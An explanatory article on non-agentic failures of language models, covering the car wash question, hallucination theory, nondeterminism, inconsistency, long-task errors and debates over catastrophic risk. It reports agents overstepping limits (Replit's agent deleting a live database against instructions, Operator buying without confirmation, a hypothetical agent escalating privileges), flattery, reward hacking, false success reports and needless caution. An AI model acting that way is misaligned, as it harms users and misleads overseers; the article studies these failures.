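# Non-agentic failures of current language models and their bearing on catastrophic risk

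## What it means for a model to fail without agency

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write code, answer medical questions and prove theorems, but they also invent facts (researchers call this hallucination), contradict themselves and get easy questions wrong. A non-agentic failure is a wrong or harmful output that one can explain without assuming the model was pursuing a goal. People who study AI risk disagree about how much such failures matter compared with the danger of a misaligned superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work and steadily pursues something its makers did not intend.

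A simple example of this kind of failure comes from a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models ten times each in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, said "walk" all ten times, and so did 32 others, mostly because the distance is short and walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, were right every time. Of 10,000 people who were asked, 71.5% chose to drive.

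GPT-5.2's advice to walk to the car wash can be explained without supposing that it wanted the car to stay dirty. Ordinary writing associates short distances with walking, and the distance outweighed everything else in the question. Stronger models have appeared since, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found that several of them still failed in November on tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

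### From predicting words to taking actions

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random selection, called sampling, is the main reason the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next.

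Training sets the probabilities in stages. The developer first trains the model to predict an enormous body of existing text, then uses examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's own answers to turn it into something like an assistant. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) describes a further stage, which produces what the industry calls reasoning models. The model writes out long chains of reasoning on problems that a computer can mark, such as those in mathematics, and training favours the chains that end in correct answers.

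An AI agent is a model of this kind that uses tools in a loop. When the model outputs a command, such as a web search or a line of code, a surrounding program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the task ends.

The word "agent" causes confusion because it has two senses. Software engineers use it for a system that can act, while philosophers and many writers on AI risk use it for something that has goals and acts to achieve them. The term "AI agent" implies only the ability to act.

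A system with tools can do real damage without having a goal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database (the live one, on which a running service depends) despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent, Operator, that bought something without the user's confirmation. A deletion like Replit's could happen without any wish to destroy, because a delete command is a string of text like any other. If the model's text contains an error message, and people in the training data who met similar messages often wiped the database and started again, the delete command gets a fair probability. The sampling step may then draw it, and the loop runs it. The bare facts of the incident don't show whether this is what happened at Replit.

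The usual example of the opposite case is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold by AI Frontiers. A very powerful AI has the task of making exactly one million paperclips. Without any malfunction, it makes them and then, because it can never be fully certain of its count, converts the solar system into equipment for counting them more accurately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the general contrast in terms of competence. A model may succeed at something people do not want, as Bostrom's AI does, or fail at something they do want, as in the small case of the car wash answer.

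### A test for goals

A single output rarely shows whether a model is pursuing a goal, so one has to vary the circumstances. Behaviour is goal-directed when it keeps steering towards the same outcome as the wording, obstacles or incentives change. Outcomes are better evidence of a goal than actions, because a goal-directed system will change its actions when it has to.

If an AI agent is denied permission to delete a file, reports the problem and moves on, there is little sign of a goal. If it instead looks for another password, and when that fails writes a script that runs with higher privileges, its actions change while its target stays the same, which looks like steering. It could still be steering towards what the user asked for, so a positive result shows that the agent has a goal, but not that the goal is bad. A tester might vary the incentives by offering a higher score for leaving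 the file alone, and see whether the agent still tries to delete it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, carried out something close to the wording part of this test. They took seven models with published weights, which let them read off exact probabilities, and computed a score for each version of the car wash question:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is above zero when the model leans towards walking. The researchers then tested 14 distances to the car wash, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is correct at every distance, so if the need to bring the car determined the answer, the score would always be below zero. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

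In all seven models the car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee shop curve (the correlations ran from 0.80 to 0.97) and simply sat lower:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

The shift δ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. Even the smallest shift divides the odds of "walk" by about seven, so the need to bring the car affected every model, but in six of the seven it was not enough to produce the right answer to the standard question. Those six switched to "drive" only once the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the standard question right, but this was because it had hardly any preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away.

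These answers change with the wording of the prompt as well as with a number that should make no difference. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 tries at the bare question but answered correctly 85% of the time when instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 tries with that instruction alone. When the same instruction was placed inside a longer prompt of the sort used in commercial products, the rate fell to between 0 and 30%. If a system were pursuing a particular outcome, good or bad, changes in wording should not divert it this easily.

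The test has limits. GPT-5.2 answered "walk" all ten times it was asked the same question, but giving a constant answer is not steering. A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one, because a system might pursue a goal clumsily or have one that the tester's changes never affected. Right answers need the same scrutiny as wrong ones. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the hidden difficulty and reverses the sensible answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored essentially 100% where the difficulty was present, but it also chose the cautious option 18% of the time where caution was unnecessary, so some of its correct answers probably came from a habit of caution.

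### Random or repeated, harmless or severe

It helps to ask of any failure whether it recurs when the same input does, and how much damage it causes.

| | Harmless | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Gemini 2.5 Pro answers the car wash question correctly in 4 runs out of 10 | An AI agent deletes a live database in one run and does the same job safely in the next |
| Repeated | GPT-5.2 says "walk" in 10 runs out of 10 | A medical model gives the same wrong dose whenever a nurse enters the patient's weight in pounds |

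The harmless examples are Wunderlich's results. The severe ones are imaginary, though Replit's deletion may have been a random failure of that sort.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how repeatable an agent's results are with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. GPT-5, which got the car wash right 7 times in 10, would score 0.16. GPT-5.2, which got it wrong every time, would score 1, the maximum. Consistent failure can be useful because an engineer can plan around a fault that always appears in the same place. Random errors can instead be handled by asking several times and taking the majority answer. This would help GPT-5 but hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is wrong more often than right, and it would not fix an error that a model repeats every time. If a thousand hospitals used the imaginary medical model, they would all give the wrong dose in the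 same week. This is a shared error, in which many copies of a model, or different models, make the same mistake at once.

According to the survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% would still have a good average score.

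Two other measures come up constantly in this field. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Pass@k suits a mathematician who needs one good proof and can throw away the bad ones. A hospital needs the model to succeed every time, so pass^k is the more relevant measure there.

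The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 depends on whether a model's errors are independent across attempts. If a model always gets the same nine questions in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong, its average, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 90%. A wide gap is therefore a sign of random error.

Some failures are hard to classify because people dispute whether a goal lies behind them. One is flattery, where a model tells users what they would like to hear. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. In 21.7% of these tasks, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and went along with the request anyway. They chose the tasks to make models fail, so the figure does not show how often this happens in everyday use. Another is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing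 without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A third is falsely reporting success, as when an AI agent announces that it has fixed a program that still crashes. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that OpenAI's newest flagship is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, and calls it "pretty misaligned". Others would call the same behaviour a bad habit left over from training.

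Deliberate misuse, where a person turns a working model to harmful ends, is a separate problem.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Chin defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global political and social order. An existential risk is narrower, a threat to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or some other permanent loss.

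Much of the dispute depends on this distinction. However many people a model's error kills, the survivors can switch the faulty system off and start to rebuild, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals might try to stop them. So someone can consistently think that model errors could kill millions and that nearly all the existential risk comes from elsewhere. Two people with identical forecasts may still want to fund work on different problems, because one mainly wants to prevent mass death and the other permanent loss. These two aims are not entirely separate, since a bad enough catastrophe could leave a society less able to cope with whatever comes next.

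There are four main views on how much non-agentic failures matter:

- Errors in critical uses are the nearer danger, because people can hand unreliable models control over things that matter long before anyone builds a superintelligence.
- More capable systems will also fail incoherently, so that AI disasters will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.
- Present errors say little about superintelligence, since they will shrink as models improve and the danger from a highly competent system with the wrong goals will remain.
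- Many of these errors are already misalignment, because flattery, reward hacking and false reports of success come from training that has taught models to aim at something other than what their users asked for.

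## How the main failures arise

Whether these failures will fade as models improve depends partly on their causes. Researchers understand some of the mechanisms fairly well, especially the one that leads models to invent facts.

### Hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes such answers to training on text, which gives a model a tendency to invent, and to the way developers score models, which preserves that tendency.

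Training can lead a model to make false statements even when the training text contains no mistakes, because some facts follow no pattern. A model that has read enough English can spell correctly in sentences it has never seen because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. If the model has never read when someone was born, it still has to assign probabilities to what follows "was born on", and in ordinary writing that is nearly always a date. The model therefore spreads its probability over the possible dates, and the one sampled is wrong about 364 times in 365.

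Kalai and colleagues make the argument exact by comparing writing with marking. Take a test in which half the statements are true ones, of the sort found in the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

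error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in marking) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones gets half the test wrong, so by this formula nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

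The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the model's marking error, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. True statements below the threshold also count as marking errors. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as real text does, and because there are few valid statements, most of that probability goes to false ones.

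A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many facts a model is missing by counting those that appear exactly once in its training text. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them were the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, roughly 20% of birthday questions will be about people whose birthday is not in the text. Facts seen once therefore matter mainly because they help estimate how many facts were never seen. A model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, but it should rarely miss a capital city, because every capital appears many times.

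Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, give the bound in full. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are one-offs, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With 100 million examples about birthdays, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points, so a one-off share of 20% gives a minimum error of 18%, less δ.

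Models also hallucinate about things that appear more than once in their training data. Invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, even though most books and articles are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Models miscount the letters in a word for a related reason. They read text in chunks that often contain several letters.

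Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between one-off facts and invented statements by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained very simple models, which choose each word based only on the previous one, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of invented statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory allows the share of invented statements to be lower than the share of one-off facts because the models also became less well calibrated, meaning their probabilities matched the real frequencies less closely.

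In a follow-up experiment, four small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, were trained on made-up biographies and showed the same link. In one of them, repeating 5% of the examples ten times each in the last stage of training reduced invention by roughly 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about what it knew best, so it less often stated facts it barely knew. Two of the other models got worse when the repetition came last and improved by only 8 to 10% when it came first. All four are tiny by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular error rate.

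#### Why models guess

Later stages of training could remove most of these errors, because a model can always answer "I don't know". For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai argues that hallucinations persist because most tests reward guessing.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. Now let an error cost 3 points:

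0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing a bad idea. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and no answer scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p > L/(1 + L), so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right.

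Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use scores like these to choose training methods and model versions, so they tend to choose versions that guess confidently when uncertain. The effect is visible in the results of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The percentages below are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

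| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | If an error costs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers added an instruction telling both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything. It got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini, and 76.7% wrong. Its low error rate without that instruction had come from declining to answer.

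Kalai and colleagues also told four of the strongest models of early 2026 what the penalty for a wrong answer would be, and varied it: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models generally declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each of them would have scored higher by refusing every question. This is good evidence that models guess too much and that common tests favour the ones that do. It is weaker evidence about how much hallucination would disappear under better scoring, because the researchers did not retrain any models.

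Models have some ability to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts. With a plain prompt, the model answered 97% of them and got 53% of those answers wrong. A second prompt asked for its confidence, offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and added some principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, the model answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong.

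The researchers made the model guess on the questions it had declined. By declining, it had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. Much of this effect does not depend on the elaborate prompt. Ranking answers by the model's stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top worked slightly better than the prompt for GPT-5 mini, but not for the other two models they tested.

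#### What happens inside the model

If a model carries information about what it does not know, something must stop that information from reaching its answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave the models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and, just before the first word of each reply, computed

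Δ = (score of the best word that would start an answer) − (score of the best word that would start an "I don't know")

A positive Δ predicts that a model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the models went on to do 97.6% of the time. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, Δ was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, so the models did distinguish between the two. Even so, Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

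Each layer of a transformer adds its contribution to a running total that determines the final scores, so the researchers could work out which parts of a network pushed Δ up or down. A small set of parts, typically about 5%, accounted for most of the decision. The parts that pushed towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted mainly in roughly the last fifth of the network, often too weakly to reverse the earlier push.

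Strengthening the abstaining parts up to threefold reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate program showed that the models contained information their own last step failed to use. It read the activity of all these parts and made the right choice 81% of the time, 12 points more often than the sign of Δ did, and it cut wrongful refusals to 12.7%.

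However, the division into answering and abstaining parts is slightly oversimplified. When the researchers removed the parts that favour answering, the models became more likely to answer and worse at distinguishing the two types of question. The study also covers only questions with no available answer. A model may give a wrong birthday for a different reason when the person's real birthday is on record.

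### Different answers to the same question

Sampling makes answers vary by design, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The program divides the model's score for each word by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(word) ∝ exp(score / T)

If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have 69% and 31% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the likelier word's probability approaches 100%. At zero, the program always takes the word with the highest score. Most commercial services can still produce different text from the same prompt at this setting, although choosing words this way should give the same text each time.

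This happens because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model computes its scores using an enormous number of additions that are subject to this rounding.

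*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this reaches the user. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and to keep its chips busy it splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so a stranger's request can alter the last digits of somebody else's scores. When the company repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, it got exactly the same result each time. The main cause therefore cannot be the unpredictable order in which a chip's many parts finish their work, which engineers had often blamed.

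A change in the last digit usually has no effect, but when two words have almost the same score, it can change which one scores higher, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on the changed word. tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) reports that when Thinking Machines sent one request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different replies, which first diverged around the 103rd token (a word or piece of a word). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a smaller test in which a model answered one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches gave the same text as the prompt alone, but the text from a batch of eight diverged at token 58. The test used only one prompt, so it doesn't measure how common this is.

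A model's output also depends on the hardware and the number format. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs from the same model on the same chip by switching between two common 16-bit formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Even without sampling, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across these setups with a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. Reasoning models are especially affected, probably because a long chain of reasoning has more near-ties between tokens where the output can diverge. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits.

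Engineers can remove this variation by using more precise numbers or by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size, though this slows the model somewhat. The model's outputs become repeatable but no more accurate. Without such a fix, an AI agent that passed a safety test on a lightly loaded server may act differently on a busy one.

Changes in wording work differently because they alter the input. The model computes its answer from every word of the prompt, including words that should not matter, and no separate step first extracts the question's meaning. Training teaches a model to treat many paraphrases alike, but does not guarantee that it will treat a new one the same way. Two extreme cases are Jo's car wash experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost its perfect score when the question was placed in a longer prompt, and the single instruction that turned GPT-5-mini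 from a cautious model into a reckless one.

### Contradictory answers to linked questions

Suppose a model gives a new railway line a 60% chance of opening by June and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance of not opening by then. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so we can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about railways. Whatever the true probabilities are, the errors in the two answers add up to at least 20 percentage points.

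Anyone who bet at these odds would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the line opens, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one of the tickets would pay out, so the bettor would spend $1.20 to get back $1 and be certain to lose 20 cents.

Contradictions like this arise because each question starts a separate calculation. The program forces the probabilities of all possible next words to add up to 100% within one calculation, but it doesn't force the model's answers in two conversations to add up. A question about a line opening and a question about a line failing to open bring in different associations, and the answers are consistent only to the extent that training happened to make them so. When both questions are in the same prompt, the problem mostly goes away, since the model can subtract its first answer from 100.

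Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) turned the betting argument into a measurement in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They generated questions about future events along with logically related ones, such as the negation of each event, and calculated the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against a model's answers. The models' answers did allow such profits, and models that allowed smaller profits also tended to forecast more accurately. But a model that gives 90% to an event and 10% to its negation is consistent and may still be badly wrong.

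An older example is that models often fail to reverse facts they learned in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) showed that models are much better at reversing a fact when it is in the prompt than when it appeared only in training, and that adding worked-out inferences to the training text reduces the gap. The problem is therefore mainly one of recall, not a general inability to make the simplest inferences, as some writers had concluded. A current model with a search tool can often work around this weakness by looking up the name.

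Inconsistency is also useful because, as Miao and Kearns mention, follow-up questions can expose an invented citation. A model that has made up an article has no stored fact about who wrote it, so it may well name different people if asked for the authors several times.

### Breakdown over long tasks

An AI agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, and a small error rate per step adds up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 of them all succeed is

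0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. This is the pass^k formula with steps in place of attempts. A modest-looking improvement in each step therefore greatly lengthens the tasks a model can manage. Going from 99% to 99.9% per step raises the number of steps it can complete with even odds from 69 to 693.

Real steps are seldom independent, and agents do better than this arithmetic suggests mainly because they correct their own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten mistakes, the rate of lasting mistakes falls to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to 90%.

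An agent can recover from a mistake only if the mistake becomes apparent while it can still be undone. Programming suits agents well in this respect because broken code often crashes or fails a test, and the agent can go back to an earlier version. But a wrong figure in a spreadsheet produces no error message, and nobody can unsend an email. When Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database, noticing the mistake afterwards could not by itself restore the data.

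One mistake can also lead to others. If an agent misreads a price at step 5, every later total that uses the price will be wrong. Earlier mistakes can make new ones more likely even in steps that don't depend on them, because a model predicts what comes next from the text so far, and a text full of mistakes is more likely to continue with another one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named some of the words at every turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy per turn fell on later turns. To test whether length alone was responsible, the researchers inserted errors into the earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on later turns, and using a larger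 model did not remove this effect. Reasoning models, which work through each turn before answering, largely avoided it.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, which rises to 5% after its first mistake. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%, because the error rate rises only after a mistake. But the average number of mistakes per run rises from 1 to about 2.5. An agent that has to correct its own mistakes therefore has more of them to correct, and is more likely to make new ones while doing so.

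The average success rate per step can also mislead because it doesn't show how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose two agents each get 99% of steps right on 100-step tasks. If the first agent's errors all fall in 1% of runs, in which every step fails, the other 99% of its runs are perfect. If the second agent always gets one particular step wrong in every task, none of its runs succeed.

### Which failures repeat and which vary

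The SimpleQA experiment gives a rough measure of how many factual errors repeat. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and withhold its answer if the two disagreed. Their reported scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, Grok 4's from 47% to 15%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to 9%. So about a third of these three models' wrong answers were repeated. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell only from 30% to 20%, so about two-thirds were repeated. It had already declined to answer about a third of the questions, which may have included many that it would have answered inconsistently.

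Invented details with no pattern behind them, such as Kalai's birthday, are the most likely to change between runs. Differences due to rounding also change, by definition, and occasional slips in a long task happen at a different step each time. Errors that come from a strong association or a misreading tend to repeat, as GPT-5.2's car wash answer did. An agent that misunderstands one step of a procedure will get stuck there on every run. The effects of wording also repeat as long as the wording stays the same, and a contradiction can persist if two questions reliably lead the model to conflicting answers.

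Sometimes a model gets a question wrong every time but gives different wrong answers. In ten trials reported by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 in some trials and 3 in others. The correct answer is 1.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) gives an example of how repeated errors defeat checks that look for disagreement. The study used an automatic filter that blocked answers if they varied between runs, changed when the question was reworded, or had little in common with the documents supplied. On ten questions where two documents contradicted each other, the filter let through seven unsupported answers from GPT-4o. The model had picked one document and stuck to it, so its answers looked consistent and well sourced. With only ten questions and a model from 2024, the test is weak evidence of how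 often this happens.

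## The view that errors in critical uses are the nearer danger

An unsupported answer that gets past a filter is harmless in a ten-question experiment but might kill someone in a hospital or a military headquarters, and people already use AI in both. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. She told *Nature* in September 2026 that "AI's low reliability and accuracy rates in critical environments" concerned her much more than extinction, and called talk of extinction "fear-mongering".

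### The argument

Those who share Khlaaf's priorities argue that unreliable systems are entering critical work before anyone has shown they are fit for it. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service in 2024 and has since signed a deal with a maker of autonomous weapons. *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report that the institute publicised in November 2026, argues that hospitals are adding AI tools quickly, often without telling nurses what has changed. It found little independent evidence that the tools work as advertised.

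An AI system can cause severe harm without pursuing a goal. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a Michigan system called MiDAS that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The paper also mentions a language model in Google's search engine that handled negation badly. When a user searched for what to do during a seizure, it returned advice on what not to do.

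Engineers can measure such failures and start reducing them now. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a model that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations. If the average liability claim costs $500,000 and every wrong answer leads to a claim, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. Nobody has the data to make the same calculation for a superintelligence. Khlaaf complained to CNN that claims about extinction are not scientific unless someone could prove or disprove them.

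Finally, proponents of this view argue that speculation about superintelligence makes present systems look more competent than they are. Raji and colleagues borrow the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that depends on the industry's exaggerations. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) adds "a veneer of inevitability" to debates about the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender thinks the problem starts with the name. "AI" covers both chatbots and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, so people can think a single technology is behind them.

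### Accidents in complex systems

Much of this thinking comes from older work on industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves shut after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. An indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling while the core was losing water.

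None of these faults alone would have caused a meltdown. Perrow blamed the plant's complexity and tight coupling. It was complex because its parts could affect one another in ways that the designers had not foreseen and the operators could not see. It was tightly coupled because events followed one another too quickly for anyone to stop and think. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely causes the others to fail. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that its engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff. He called such an accident "normal" because it comes from the structure of the system, not because it happens often. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds new interactions.

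Language models can make a system both more complex and more tightly coupled. If an AI agent reads a company's email and can also approve its payments, a misread email can trigger a payment, even though nobody meant to connect the two. AI also speeds things up. According to a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast in August 2026, humans would always decide when to shoot, while AI tools cut some military processes from hours or days to seconds. If people have to keep up with the tools, they will have little time to notice a mistake.

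Perrow's critics reply that some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, run complex and tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. His theory is also hard to test, because it is about as consistent with ten years without an accident as with a disaster.

### Certification for a defined use

Aviation engineers are more hopeful than Perrow. Before an aircraft carries passengers, they try to show that each of its systems is safe enough for its job. They list the ways each function could fail and grade the failures by their consequences. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into five levels and requires the most evidence for software whose failure could cause a crash. Regulators generally want the probability of a failure that could destroy an airliner to be below one in a billion per hour of flight. Raji and colleagues suggest DO-178C as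 a template for AI, along with similar standards for cars and industrial electronics.

Testing alone can't establish a failure rate that low. By the pass^k formula, a system that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. A clean record is good evidence that the failure rate is below p only if a system with that rate would probably have failed at least once. The chance of a clean record drops to 5% when n is about 3/p, so it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. This is why developers of critical aircraft software also have to justify its design, for instance by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. Nobody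 knows how to do this for a large neural network, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

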